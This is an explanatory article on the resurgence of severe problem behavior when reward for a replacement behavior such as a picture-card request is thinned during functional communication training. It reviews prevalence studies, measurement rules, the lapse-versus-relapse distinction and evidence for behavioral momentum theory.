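# Reducing Reward for Replacement Behavior Without Relapse: Schedule Thinning and the Prevention of Resurgence

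## What is resurgence, and why must reward for a replacement behavior be reduced?

Resurgence is the return of an old behavior when the reward for a newer one gets worse. The old behavior had faded after it stopped earning a reward. Psychologists have produced resurgence in rats, pigeons and people. It matters to clinicians who treat severe problem behavior such as self-injury or aggression, often in children with autism or intellectual disability. The usual treatment rewards an acceptable behavior far more often than a family can keep up, so the reward has to be reduced, and this can bring the problem behavior back.

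Suppose that when a child hits people, an adult usually responds by giving the child a tablet. A therapist teaches the child to hand over a picture card instead. Handing over the card now gets the child the tablet every time, and hitting never does. With this treatment, hitting usually drops to a small fraction of its old rate, and the child then goes home.

Fisher, Greer and Fuhrman (2015), in *Michigan Autism Training Video Treatment Manual*, note that children who have learned the new request often make it at very high rates (one who has learned to ask for breaks may ask for a break from every school task). They also make it when a parent cannot respond, for instance while tending a baby. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, add the example of a tablet with a dead battery. In each of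 these situations, the card doesn't work even though nobody has made a mistake, and the child can return to the problem behavior that got them a tablet for years.

A few such failures can undo the treatment. Strohmeier, Thuman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning* that when caregivers miss chances to reward the request, the problem behavior may come back, and caregivers may then relapse too by giving in, so that hitting earns the tablet again. Clinicians therefore use schedule thinning, in which they make the reward for the replacement response less frequent, more delayed or shorter in a planned way, before it drops off haphazardly at home. Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, describe the endpoint as a schedule that a parent can manage alongside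 other family duties.

Thinning worsens the reward for the replacement behavior, so the same step that makes the treatment practical can also lead to resurgence. In most of the cases that Briggs and colleagues reviewed, problem behavior rose at some point during thinning.

### Reinforcement, extinction and schedules

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. "Reward" is the everyday word for it, though a reinforcer need not be a treat. For a child who hits to get out of schoolwork, the reinforcer is the break from work.

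Extinction means withholding the reinforcement that used to follow a behavior. *Some Dimensions of Recurrent Operant Behavior* (Lattal and Wacker, 2015) points out that researchers also use the word for the resulting decline in behavior. Withholding reinforcement doesn't always produce that decline quickly, and a therapist may withhold the tablet for many sessions while the hitting continues. When clinicians speak of putting a behavior "on extinction", they mean withholding the reinforcement.

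A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn the reinforcer. Under a fixed-ratio schedule, the reinforcer follows a set number of responses. A fixed-ratio 5 schedule reinforces every fifth response, and fixed-ratio 1, the schedule on which the child with the card starts, reinforces every response. Under a variable-interval schedule, the reinforcer follows the first response after an interval that varies around an average length. Psychology of Learning's *Reinforcement Schedules*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of a supervisor who visits an office 26 times a year without warning. The staff work steadily because they can't predict the visits.

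On a fixed-ratio 1 schedule, a child who asks twice as often gets the tablet twice as often. A variable-interval schedule limits how often the child can get it. Mitteer and colleagues describe ten-minute sessions in which the reinforcer became available every 40 seconds on average and lasted 20 seconds each time. Each cycle takes about a minute, so a child who hands over the card thirty times in a session still gets the tablet only about ten times. Researchers call a schedule with frequent reward dense and one with infrequent reward lean. In the same research program, a dense schedule for problem behavior might make the reinforcer available every 20 seconds on average, and a lean one every 90 seconds.

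### The treatment

The treatment in the opening case is functional communication training, which Carr and Durand described in 1985. It teaches a request that earns the same reinforcer the problem behavior used to earn. The clinician begins with a functional analysis, a set of test conditions that show whether attention, an object such as a tablet, or escape from a demand keeps the problem behavior going. The clinician can't tell this from the form of the behavior alone, since one child may hit for attention and kick to escape. Next, the clinician picks a request that takes little effort. For children who do not speak or who refuse to, Fisher and colleagues favor touching or handing over a card, partly because a therapist can immediately guide the child's hand to the card and deliver the reinforcer, avoiding a long wait in which the child is likely to hit. Every request earns the reinforcer,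 and problem behavior no longer does, which is called extinction. In a series of 25 applications that Briggs and colleagues summarize, this combination cut problem behavior by an average of 92%. Thinning begins only after this step. A therapist may start with periods of a few seconds in which the request does not work, then lengthen them until, for example, one minute in which it works alternates with four in which it does not.

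The method suits problem behavior that other people reward. When the behavior is rewarding in itself, as some self-stimulation is, a clinician usually cannot withhold the reward or give it in exchange for a card.

### The three-phase test

Researchers study resurgence using a three-phase procedure that models a treatment and its failure. Podlesnik, Ritchey and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Systematic Review of Procedures and Analyses*, call the phases Training, Elimination and Testing. The laboratory terms "target response" and "alternative response" correspond to what clinicians call problem behavior and replacement behavior.

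In Training, the old behavior, such as a rat's lever pressing or the child's hitting, earns the reinforcer. The therapist works with the child in a padded room and hands over the tablet after the child hits. This reproduces what happened at home and provides a baseline rate for judging later changes. Mitteer and colleagues continued this phase for at least five sessions, and until the rate was no longer falling or varying widely between sessions.

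In the Elimination phase, which represents treatment, the old behavior is on extinction and the replacement behavior produces the reinforcer. Mitteer and colleagues ended this phase after a set number of sessions, provided that problem behavior had fallen enough, typically by at least 85%.

In Testing, neither behavior is rewarded, so the child gets no tablet for handing over the card or for hitting. Typically the old behavior rises for a while, which is the resurgence, and then declines along with the replacement.

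Total extinction is the simplest way to run the last phase, but Podlesnik and colleagues list other changes that have brought an old response back: a lower rate of reward for the replacement, a smaller reward, punishment, or more effort for the same return. Thinning is one of these milder changes because the replacement still earns a reward some of the time. The standard test is therefore closer to a sudden, complete loss of reward than to a careful step of thinning, and a treatment that fails it may still prevent relapse when reward is reduced gradually.

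The return of the old behavior also shows that withholding the tablet did not erase what the child learned about hitting. Podlesnik and colleagues conclude that extinction changes performance through new learning and leaves the original learning in place. Theories differ on why losing reward for one behavior should bring back another. Lattal and Wacker warn against explaining that a child hits "because of resurgence", since resurgence is only the label for what the child did. In *On the Rediscovery of the Principle of Resurgence* (2015), however, the psychologist Robert Epstein defends resurgence as a law of behavior that one may use, with care, to explain a particular case as well as to predict it.

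### Other ways a behavior comes back

Four other effects look similar from across the room. What separates them is the event that sets them off.

- An extinction burst is a temporary increase in a behavior just after its own reward stops. Parents who have always ended tantrums with candy decide to hold out, and the next tantrum is the worst yet, in the example from Psychology of Learning.
- Renewal follows a change of setting. A child stops hitting in the clinic, with trained therapists, and hits again in the kitchen at home, even though the parents follow the same rules.
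- Reinstatement follows the return of free reward. A pupil's disruptive behavior used to earn the teacher's attention and has faded under extinction; the teacher then attends to the pupil for some unrelated reason, and the disruption starts again.
- Spontaneous recovery needs only the passage of time. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate to a metronome that came before food, and stopped when the food stopped. After a break of minutes to hours they salivated to it again, as Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, recount.

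In resurgence, an old behavior returns because a different behavior has lost reward. This can happen even if the setting stays the same, no free reward is given, and the old behavior has gone unrewarded for weeks.

Outside the laboratory, these effects can occur together. A child's first week home from a clinic brings a new setting and, very probably, fewer rewards for the card, so if hitting returns, the cause could be renewal, resurgence or both. Researchers also have trouble separating the effects. In the first of the studies that Mitteer and colleagues pooled, therapists gave a free reward about every 200 seconds during the last phase to make the switch to extinction harder to notice. They later stopped because the free rewards might have been causing reinstatement. Researchers also disagree about whether the effects are distinct. Bouton and colleagues have proposed that resurgence, reinstatement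 and spontaneous recovery are all forms of renewal, in which the loss or return of reward, or the passing of time, acts as the change of context. Others, including Podlesnik, think that different conditions control resurgence and renewal.

### How researchers measure it

Children vary widely in how often they hit, so researchers usually compare each child with their own baseline, the average rate while problem behavior was still rewarded. A common criterion is an 80% reduction from baseline. In the gradual thinning that Strohmeier and colleagues describe, a clinician might lengthen the child's wait only after three consecutive sessions at that level. Some teams, including Mitteer's, require an 85% reduction.

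The other usual measure is the proportion of baseline, which is the rate of problem behavior in a session divided by the average rate before treatment, generally taken over the last five baseline sessions. Suppose the child hit 4, 6, 5, 5 and 5 times a minute in those five sessions, an average of 5. At least an 80% reduction then means at most 1 hit a minute, or a proportion of at most 0.20. During treatment the child hits once every two minutes, so the proportion is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10, a 90% reduction. When the card stops working, the rate rises to 3 a minute, and the proportion to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. Hitting is now six times as frequent as it was during treatment but still 40% below baseline. A value above 1.0 would mean that the child was hitting more than before treatment.

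Because the proportion is calculated by dividing by the baseline rate, it can mislead when two conditions have different baselines. In an example from Mitteer and colleagues, a child shows 2 responses a minute in one condition, after a baseline of 8, and 4 a minute in another, after a baseline of 4. The second condition is twice as bad by raw rate but four times as bad by proportion (1.0 versus 0.25). Part of the first condition's apparent success comes from its high starting rate. The raw rate is arguably what matters to the person being hit. Mitteer and colleagues calculated the results both ways for two of their treatment groups.

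Briggs and colleagues used a rule to decide whether resurgence had occurred at each step of thinning. They compared the first three sessions after the step with the last five before it, and counted resurgence if the highest rate after the step exceeded the highest rate before. For example, rates of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0 before the step and 2.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after it would count as resurgence. The rule is sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. If a child who once hit ten times a minute went from no hits to one in ten minutes, that would also count, even though the new rate is only 1% of baseline. The rule also makes resurgence look more common than extinction bursts, because a burst is usually defined as behavior above its baseline level, while this rule requires only that behavior exceed its level in the previous step of treatment. Lattal and Wacker think comparison with baseline is probably more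 useful in clinical work, where the concern is whether the treatment's effect lasts.

### From rats to the clinic

The first laboratory report of resurgence seems to be Carey's, from 1951. Carey's rats earned reinforcers on a single bar in two ways, with one press or with two presses spaced apart. One group learned the single press first and then the pair, and the other learned them in the opposite order. When all reward stopped, the recent pattern declined and the earlier one came back. Carey called this "regression". In 1970, Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath used the three-phase form in a paper on rewarding a competing behavior during extinction.

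Epstein found the effect by accident. While working with B. F. Skinner, he had two pigeons that pecked a moving spot of light more than 150 times a minute because the spot reliably came before food. When food and spot began to arrive independently of each other, pecking fell to about 15 pecks a minute in one bird and 5 in the other. Epstein disconnected the feeder to eliminate the remaining pecks. About ten minutes later, one bird began pecking fast, and soon the other did too. He checked the equipment and found nothing wrong. He and Skinner published the result in 1980 without an explanation. The following year, Epstein reasoned that food in the middle period had rewarded whatever else the birds happened to be doing, and that when the food ended, those other behaviors weakened and the pecking returned.

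Epstein's 1983 experiment was better controlled. Six pigeons earned food by pecking one of two keys, and then pecking was put on extinction for 1 to 12 sessions before any replacement was available. This order addressed a standing concern about the three-phase test, that the old response comes back only because it never went away. The birds next earned food 20 times for a different response, one they could not perform while pecking. When that response stopped producing food, all six went back to the key that had once produced it. They hardly touched the other key, so a general increase in activity cannot explain the result. Epstein later learned that he had rediscovered an old idea. Clark Hull had trained rats to run a 20-foot alley for food and then a 40-foot one, and when he withheld the food, the rats tended to stop at the 20-foot mark.

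Clinical work followed slowly. Lieving and colleagues reported in 2004 that when aggression stopped earning a reward, an earlier form of problem behavior, disruption, re-emerged. This left open what would happen with a child who had learned to ask for the reward instead. Volkert's doctoral dissertation, *An applied evaluation of resurgence* (2007), examined that question in functional communication training, and Volkert, Lerman and colleagues published a study of five children in 2009. They also found resurgence, including in problem behavior that had earned an escape from demands. Volkert had set out to test the new request on a thin schedule, which is what most families will use, as well as on complete extinction.

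## How often does problem behavior return during thinning, and does it stay?

Volkert's study showed that resurgence can happen during treatment, but its five children were too few to show how often. Briggs and colleagues reanalyzed the session records of 25 consecutive treatments, which Greer and colleagues had published in 2016 without discussing resurgence. The 20 patients were aged 2 to 19, and most had an intellectual disability. Some had problem behavior with more than one reinforcer and received a separate treatment for each. The records contained 111 thinning steps. At each step, the therapists made the reward less often available, shorter or lower in quality. For example, the card might stop working for 60 seconds at a time instead of 30, or earn 30 seconds of tablet instead of 60, or earn a break from work without the tablet that used to come with it.

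Problem behavior resurged at least once in 19 of the 25 treatments (76%), and at 47 of the 111 thinning steps (42%). The share of treatments is higher because each treatment had between four and five steps on average, and problem behavior could resurge at any of them. If the risk had been 42% at every step, about nine in ten treatments would have had at least one resurgence. The lower actual share may mean that resurgence was concentrated in some children, though treatments with only a few steps would also lower it.

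| What the problem behavior used to earn | Treatments with resurgence | Steps with resurgence |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from demands | 8 of 8 (100%) | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| Attention plus an object or activity | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Attention | 3 of 4 (75%) | 10 of 27 (37%) |
| An object or activity, such as a tablet | 6 of 9 (67%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Control over what other people do | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

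Escape treatments look much the worst when we count how many had any resurgence. But they had about five steps each, while treatments involving an object or activity had fewer than three, so they had more chances for resurgence. The gap is smaller when we count steps instead, with resurgence in 50% of escape steps and 44% of object or activity steps. There may still be a real difference. When clinicians thin the reward, a child who hits to get a tablet has to wait longer, whereas a child who hits to escape schoolwork has to do more of it, or at least sit through more instructions. Briggs and colleagues suggest that this could matter, but consider their groups too small and uneven to compare directly.

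The increases were often large. At the 47 steps with resurgence, the highest rate of problem behavior averaged 13% of baseline before the step and 66% after it. For a child who hit five times a minute before treatment, the worst ten-minute session would go from six or seven hits to 33. At eight steps, the highest rate reached or exceeded the average rate before treatment. These were 7% of all the steps, but they were spread across six treatments, almost a quarter of the total.

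### How much of this is chance?

Briggs and colleagues counted resurgence when the highest rate of problem behavior in the three sessions after a step exceeded the highest rate in the five sessions before it. If a step has no effect and a child's rate varies only at random, the highest of the eight sessions is equally likely to be any of them. This rule could therefore record resurgence at 3 in 8 steps, or 37.5%, by chance alone.

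The true chance level must be lower than that, because children in a successful treatment have many sessions with no problem behavior, and a run of eight zeros doesn't count as resurgence. For a rough check, Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, applied the same rule to 749 occasions on which a patient got a new therapist, setting or task while the reward stayed the same. Problem behavior rose after 25% of these changes. Some of those increases were presumably genuine renewal, so the chance level in that clinic was at most 25%. If it is similar elsewhere, thinning raises the risk, but by less than the 42% figure suggests.

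The size of the increases also suggests a real effect. When problem behavior returned, it peaked on average at two-thirds of its old rate, which is hard to explain as ordinary variation in children whose worst recent session was at 0.13. That average does, however, leave out the 64 steps without resurgence.

The rule can also miss a real increase. Suppose a child hits 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 times a minute in the five sessions before a step, and 0.9 times a minute in each of the next three. The average has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, but the step doesn't count because the rate reached 1 in one earlier session. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a looser rule that uses only the previous two sessions. For the same children and sessions, it raised the share of changes followed by renewal from 25% to 40%.

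### What other clinics found

*Prevalence of resurgence during thinning of multiple schedules of reinforcement* (Muething, Pavlov and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis using five years of records from an intensive day program. The therapists there used multiple schedules, in which periods when the request works alternate with periods when it does not, each with its own signal. Resurgence occurred at 97 of 239 steps (40.6%), very close to the earlier result.

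When resurgence occurred, the rate in the first session after the step was seven times the average of the five sessions before it. This figure isn't directly comparable to the fivefold increase in Briggs's data, because Briggs and colleagues compared the highest rate after the step with the highest rate before it. If a child's rates are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0 before a step and 2.4 just after it, the increase is sixfold relative to the earlier peak and twentyfold relative to the earlier average.

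Mitteer, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *On the scope and characteristics of relapse when treating severe destructive behavior*, counted both resurgence and renewal in 25 consecutive treatments. Resurgence occurred in 76% of the treatments and renewal in 69%, but only about a third of the individual changes in reward or context brought problem behavior back. The parent of a child about to start thinning probably needs the rate per treatment, while a therapist planning the next step needs the rate per change.

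Mitteer and colleagues' 2022 study also tracked the replacement behavior, meaning requests and compliance with instructions. It sometimes broke down at the same changes where problem behavior returned, and this happened more often than one would expect from how common each was separately. When a child stops using the card just as the hitting returns, the therapist has less to reward. The risk did not seem to fall at later changes, so a few smooth steps at the start are little reassurance about the rest.

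Resurgence was far more common in Briggs's data than extinction bursts were in earlier research. Lerman and Iwata found bursts in 36% of treatments that used extinction alone, and in 12% of those that added another procedure, such as reward for an alternative behavior. The stricter definition of a burst accounts for part of the gap, but Briggs and colleagues also point to thinning. At the start of treatment the card always works, which probably helps keep bursts rare. Thinning introduces periods when the card doesn't work, and during those periods the child is back on extinction alone.

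### Most treatments succeed anyway

Greer and colleagues reached their target schedule while keeping problem behavior low in 22 of 25 treatments (88%). The target schedule included periods of at least four minutes in which requests went unrewarded. Briggs and colleagues later found resurgence in 19 of the same 25 treatments. Since only three treatments failed, at least 16 of the 19 with resurgence still succeeded. Greer and colleagues had to add other procedures to thinning in 28% of the treatments.

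Briggs and colleagues report that problem behavior decreased again after every resurgence. They also point out that highly trained therapists ran the sessions in a specialized clinic. If a child hits for ten minutes to get a tablet, a therapist there can keep it out of reach, but a parent may well hand it over, which would reward the hitting and probably prolong it.

### Is a brief return a relapse?

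Behavior analysts have used "relapse" both for a single afternoon of problem behavior in the clinic and for a treatment failure that sends a child back to the hospital. Brown (2025) argues for separating the two in *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"*. Addiction researchers already make this distinction. One study of opioid users defined a lapse as the first use after abstinence and a relapse as the return to regular use.

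For Brown, a lapse is a temporary increase in problem behavior that subsides if everyone carries on with the treatment. A relapse is a more severe and prolonged return that comes from a change in what the behavior earns or in how well the treatment works. Carrying on may not be enough to end it. Brown describes three ways this can happen:

- The adults stop following the treatment, so that hitting earns the tablet again.
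- The behavior starts to earn something new. A child whose parents have learned to ignore hitting for attention starts school, finds the work hard, and discovers that hitting gets a break. Brown and colleagues looked at 22 people who had returned to intensive treatment, and found a new reinforcer in about 20% of the cases.
- The treatment stops working even though the adults apply it correctly. Ricketts and colleagues followed a person whose severe self-injury had fallen by 99.9%. It stayed very low for 32 months, then rose abruptly and remained high for the next 12. Brown gives habituation to a punishing stimulus as the likely cause, so the case says little about treatments that depend on reward.

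In these terms, resurgence during thinning is a lapse, and the usual advice is to keep going. Brown goes further and claims that, for behavior that other people reward, a lapse cannot turn into a relapse unless somebody makes a mistake. Brown reasons that if hitting never earns the tablet again, it will eventually fade. Briggs's data fit this claim, since every resurgence subsided with therapists who rarely made mistakes.

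The best figures on how long these increases last concern renewal, and come from the same 749 changes that Aggarwal and colleagues studied. In *Latency and persistence of renewal in an intensive outpatient clinic*, O'Brien, Pauls and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the increases were over within one session, but 32% lasted for three sessions or more and 12% for five or more. Larger increases tended to last longer. Aggarwal and colleagues found that problem behavior rarely fell all the way back to its previous level, even after five sessions. The two findings are probably compatible, because a rate can fall below its earlier peak and still be above its earlier average.

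The sessions in that clinic lasted five minutes, so five of them amount to 25 minutes of treatment, which supports the word "lapse". Resurgence could last longer than renewal, though, because a thinning step leaves the child with less reward for as long as the new schedule is in force. In renewal, a child can get used to a new therapist who gives the same rewards as the old one.

Duration is also a poor measure of harm. Brown accepts that a single instance of eye gouging can cause serious injury. If a child used to hit their own head five times a minute, a ten-minute session at 0.66 of baseline would contain 33 blows, yet it would count as a lapse if the behavior had gone by the next session. Brown's distinction helps a clinician decide whether to keep or reassess the treatment, but the clinician needs to judge separately how much protection the child needs. Briggs and colleagues recommend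 padded surfaces, protective equipment, staff who can give first aid, and a rule for stopping the session as soon as skin reddens or bleeds, but few families have all of this at home.

The two are also hard to tell apart as they happen. Brown suggests watching the parents carry out the treatment. If they are making mistakes, the clinician should retrain them and see whether problem behavior falls. If they are doing everything right and problem behavior stays high, something else has probably changed, and a new functional analysis may be necessary. Brown suspects that clinicians currently consider relapse only after problem behavior has continued for a long time.

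### After the child goes home

Nobody knows how often a lasting relapse follows when parents miss requests and then give in to the hitting. Brown found many studies of temporary increases in problem behavior but very few of prolonged ones, partly because a relapse may come months or years after the clinic stops collecting data.

Wacker, Harding and colleagues (2013), in *An Evaluation of Resurgence During Functional Communication Training*, followed three children through six to nine months of treatment at home. The children were between one and three years old at the start, and their aggression, self-injury and destruction of property had gotten them out of small tasks such as picking up blocks. Their mothers ran the sessions while the researchers coached them. A child who finished the task and then asked to play, for instance by pressing a switch with a "play" card on it, got a one- or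 two-minute break with toys.

From time to time, the mothers ran test sessions in which neither asking nor problem behavior earned a break. Problem behavior resurged in every round of tests. One girl, Rose, was tested about seven weeks and five months into treatment, and a boy, Jasper, at about eight weeks, five months and seven months. Both children showed less problem behavior in the final round than in the first, and it fell again after treatment resumed. Several months of successful treatment therefore reduced resurgence but did not eliminate it. Wacker and colleagues had found in 2011 that resurgence eventually fell to zero or nearly zero when they continued treatment and repeated the tests over a long period.

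Problem behavior returned less during thinning than in these tests. Rose's and Jasper's mothers gradually raised the work from two tasks a session to four and then eight, and problem behavior stayed about as low as before. In the tests, a complete loss of reward still brought it back after five months or more.

Rose's results also complicate the link that Mitteer and colleagues found in 2022 between the return of problem behavior and the loss of the replacement behavior. In her tests, problem behavior rose and her requests mostly stopped, but she still completed nearly all of her tasks, which shows that a child can stop using one learned skill while keeping another.

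The study included only three children, and their families had unusual support. Observers recorded the mothers following the procedure correctly 99 to 100% of the time, but with a coach in the room. The mothers were also supposed to practice on their own for 10 to 15 minutes a day, but nobody checked whether they did. The study therefore shows that parents can run the treatment well with regular help, but not how well they run it without a coach.

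Problem behavior may also recover spontaneously over a weekend if the family takes time off from the treatment, and if the tablet is then unavailable on Monday, resurgence may add to that recovery. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) tested this combination with 80 university students playing a computer game. The students first learned to destroy enemy planes by clicking one key. Then that key stopped working and a second key worked instead. The test had four groups of 20 students. One group had a 48-hour break before the test, one found that the second key no longer worked either, one had both, and one had neither.

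The break and the loss of reward each brought back clicking on the first key. Students who had both the break and the loss clicked it 19.7 times a minute on average, significantly more than students who had only one. The rates for the break alone and the loss alone added up to 21.6, which did not differ significantly from 19.7, so Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues concluded that the effects are additive. The sum slightly overstates the rate that additive effects would produce, because it counts twice the few clicks that students would have made anyway. The test also had only four trials of four seconds each, and the researchers note that other reward rates or longer breaks could give a different result.

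Even so, the finding suggests that families should be especially careful to honor requests just after a holiday or a weekend off. Moving from the clinic to the home may be riskier still. In experiments with adults by Ritchey and colleagues, removing the reward for the newer response and returning to the original setting at the same time brought back more of the old response than the sum of their separate effects.

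## Do leaner reward and longer treatment prevent resurgence?

Problem behavior often returns when a request stops working, so clinicians want to arrange the earlier stages of treatment so that less of it comes back. Many researchers have looked to behavioral momentum theory, which grew out of laboratory research on schedules of reinforcement. The theory leads to three recommendations: rewarding problem behavior less often during baseline, rewarding the replacement response less often during treatment, and continuing treatment for longer. Researchers have tried all three with children, and the benefits are smaller and less reliable than the theory predicts.

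### Rate and persistence

In behavioral momentum theory, the rate of a behavior depends on the reward it earns, while its persistence when disrupted depends on all the reward received in that setting, including reward for doing something else. The name comes from an analogy with Newton's laws of motion, in which rate corresponds to velocity and reward to mass, so a behavior that occurs at a low rate can still be hard to disrupt, just as a loaded truck is hard to stop even when it is moving slowly.

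Podlesnik and Shahan (2009), in *Behavioral momentum and relapse of extinguished operant responding*, found this pattern in animals. They added free rewards in the presence of one signal but not another. The animals responded more slowly during the signal with free rewards, but their responding there lasted longer in extinction and came back more strongly afterward in tests of resurgence, renewal and reinstatement.

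During treatment, the card often earns the tablet in the same room where hitting used to earn it. In *A model of resurgence based on behavioral momentum theory*, Shahan and Sweeney (2011) proposed that this reward suppresses hitting while it continues, but also makes hitting more persistent by adding to the total reward in the room. When the card stops working, the suppression ends but the added persistence remains. Some clinical evidence is consistent with this model. Mace and colleagues saw more resurgence after functional communication training with extinction than after extinction alone, as Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018) recount in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*.

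### The equation

Shahan and Sweeney expressed the idea as an equation:

log(Bt/B0) = −t(kRa + c + dr) / (r + Ra)^b

- Bt is the rate of problem behavior at time t, and B0 is its average rate in baseline, so Bt/B0 is the proportion of baseline. The logarithm is to base 10.
- t is the time since problem behavior stopped earning reward, usually counted in sessions.
- r is the rate of reward for problem behavior in baseline, and Ra is the rate of reward for the replacement response in treatment.
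- c is the effect of breaking the link between problem behavior and its reward.
- d reflects how noticeable the change from reward to extinction is. It multiplies r because losing frequent reward is a bigger change than losing infrequent reward.
- k is how strongly each unit of replacement reward suppresses problem behavior. Fisher and colleagues write it as p.
- b is how much persistence depends on the rate of reward. Fisher and colleagues set it at 0.5, which makes the bottom of the fraction a square root.

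The top of the fraction contains everything that reduces problem behavior, and the bottom contains the "mass" that resists the reduction. When the card stops working, kRa falls to zero because the child no longer gets the reward that suppressed problem behavior. But Ra stays in the bottom because the child's history of reward in that room has not changed.

An example with illustrative values shows the size of the effect. Suppose that k = 0.05, c = 1, d = 0.001 and b = 0.5, with rewards counted per hour. A dense schedule gives 120 rewards an hour and a lean one gives 30. The test begins in the session after treatment ends.

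| Arrangement | Problem behavior in last treatment session | Problem behavior in first test session |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward throughout, 5 treatment sessions | 0.5% of baseline | 37% of baseline |
| Lean reward for problem behavior in baseline | 0.1% | 31% |
| Lean reward for the replacement response | 9% | 28% |
| 15 treatment sessions | Close to 0% | 7% |
| All three changes together | Close to 0% | Under 1% |

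Each change reduces resurgence, and combining them reduces it most. However, lean reward for the replacement response suppresses problem behavior less during treatment (9% of baseline remains, compared with 0.5%). According to the equation, longer treatment should have the largest effect of the three changes, because the number of sessions multiplies the whole fraction, whereas the reward rates matter mainly through a square root. Tripling the length of treatment should therefore reduce resurgence more than cutting either reward rate to a quarter.

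Usual practice goes against this advice. Fisher and colleagues point out that clinicians typically reward every instance of problem behavior in baseline, to match the functional analysis, and then every request when treatment begins. Clinicians may also move on soon after the treatment starts to work.

### Four studies with children

Mitteer and colleagues pooled four studies that their research group published between 2018 and 2023. One study tested all three changes together, and the others each tested one change alone. Each child served as their own comparison, alternating between a condition with the change and one without it. In the study that tested all three changes, for example, one condition had lean schedules and three times as many treatment sessions as the other. The two conditions took place in rooms that differed in features such as the color of the lights and posters.

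The pool included 24 children aged 3 to 16. Mitteer and colleagues excluded three who showed little resurgence in either condition, since the change had little to reduce. For the other 21, they averaged the first three test sessions in each condition and calculated how much lower the average was with the change. For example, a boy named Corey averaged 0.11 of baseline with all three changes and 0.59 without them, a reduction of 81%.

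| Change | Children with less resurgence, by proportion of baseline | Median reduction | Children with less resurgence, by raw rate | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean reward for problem behavior in baseline | 6 of 6 | 67% | 3 of 6 | 10% |
| Lean reward for the replacement response | 1 of 3 | −97% | 1 of 3 | −48% |
| Longer treatment | 4 of 6 | 47% | 4 of 6 | 37% |
| All three together | 6 of 6 | 64% | 4 of 6 | 32% |

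A negative number means resurgence was worse with the change. The median child's problem behavior, as a proportion of baseline, was nearly twice as high with lean reward for the replacement response as with dense reward.

In two of the rows, all six children did better with the change, measured by proportion of baseline. If a change did nothing, that would happen only about once in 64 tries. But the combination did no better on this measure than lean baseline reward alone, although the equation predicts that it should do much better, so lean baseline reward may have produced the whole benefit. The changes also seldom prevented resurgence. In 16 of the 21 children, problem behavior resurged in at least one session of each condition.

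Mitteer and colleagues' groups were too small for statistical tests, and there is little other clinical evidence. Kranak, Falligant and colleagues (2025), in *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice*, searched ten journals for studies published from 2014 to 2024 that used either behavioral momentum theory or its main rival, a choice-based model, to plan the treatment of problem behavior. They found seven studies, and in three of them the treatments planned with a model lasted better. However, the seven appear to overlap heavily with the studies that Mitteer and colleagues pooled.

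### How the measure can reverse the result

Owen, a 15-year-old whose problem behavior got him out of demands, was in the group that tested lean baseline reward. He had much less resurgence in the lean condition when it was measured as a proportion of baseline, a reduction close to his group's median of 67%. But his raw rate was higher in the lean condition, at 11 responses a minute compared with 9.8 in the dense condition.

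Both results are correct. They can differ because Owen's problem behavior occurred far more often in baseline under the lean schedule, probably about three times as often. When reward is infrequent, a child may have to hit many times before one hit earns the tablet or the break.

For other children, the choice of measure mattered less. Erica, who received all three changes, made 1 response a minute with them and 5.5 without them, and her proportions showed much the same pattern.

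Lean baseline reward raises the baseline rate of hitting, so a comparison by proportion counts the extra hitting it caused in its favor. Mitteer and colleagues argue that its benefit is probably not just due to the calculation, since half of the children still did better by raw rate. But we would also expect half to do better if the change made no difference. The result for the combination, four of six, would occur by chance at least a third of the time.

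Lean baseline reward also has a drawback, because the children averaged 6.3 instances of problem behavior a minute under it, or more than 60 in a ten-minute session. Mitteer and colleagues suggest that clinicians might reserve it for behavior that does no serious harm, such as ripping paper, or for milder behavior that usually comes before an attack. Even then, a clinician controls reward during only a few baseline sessions, and the child may have spent years at home earning the tablet by hitting, at a rate that nobody recorded.

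### Does longer treatment help?

*A preliminary evaluation of treatment duration on the resurgence of destructive behavior* (2019) set out to isolate the effect of time in treatment. Its results barely depend on the measure, because both conditions had the same baseline schedule. Longer treatment had the largest median reduction in the pool by raw rate, but individual results ranged from an 82% reduction to a 61% increase by proportion of baseline.

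Greer, Shahan and colleagues (2022) tested a considerably wider range of durations in *Further evaluation of treatment duration on the resurgence of destructive behavior* and still found no consistent effect. Laureano and colleagues reanalyzed 40 clinical cases and found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between time in treatment and the size of resurgence. Some laboratory studies have found a benefit from longer treatment, but others have not. Winterbauer and colleagues gave rats 4, 12 or 36 sessions of reward for a replacement response, and all three groups showed similar resurgence. On the evidence so far, a family should not expect a longer stay in the clinic to protect against relapse by itself.

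In the home study by Wacker and colleagues, resurgence shrank over several months of treatment, which may seem to conflict with this finding. But the children also got practice with the loss of reward through repeated tests, so the study cannot separate the effect of that practice from the effect of more time in treatment.

Mitteer and colleagues see no reason for clinicians to delay thinning in the hope that extra weeks of dense reward will prevent resurgence.

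### Does leaner reward for the request help?

Experiments with rats give some support to leaner reward for the replacement response. Trask, Schepers and Bouton (2015), in *Context change explains resurgence after the extinction of operant behavior*, describe an experiment in which resurgence occurred when food had been available every 30 or 60 seconds on average, but not when it had been available every 90 or 120 seconds. The rate seems to matter less among very dense schedules, since rats rewarded about every 10 seconds and rats rewarded about every 30 seconds showed similar resurgence.

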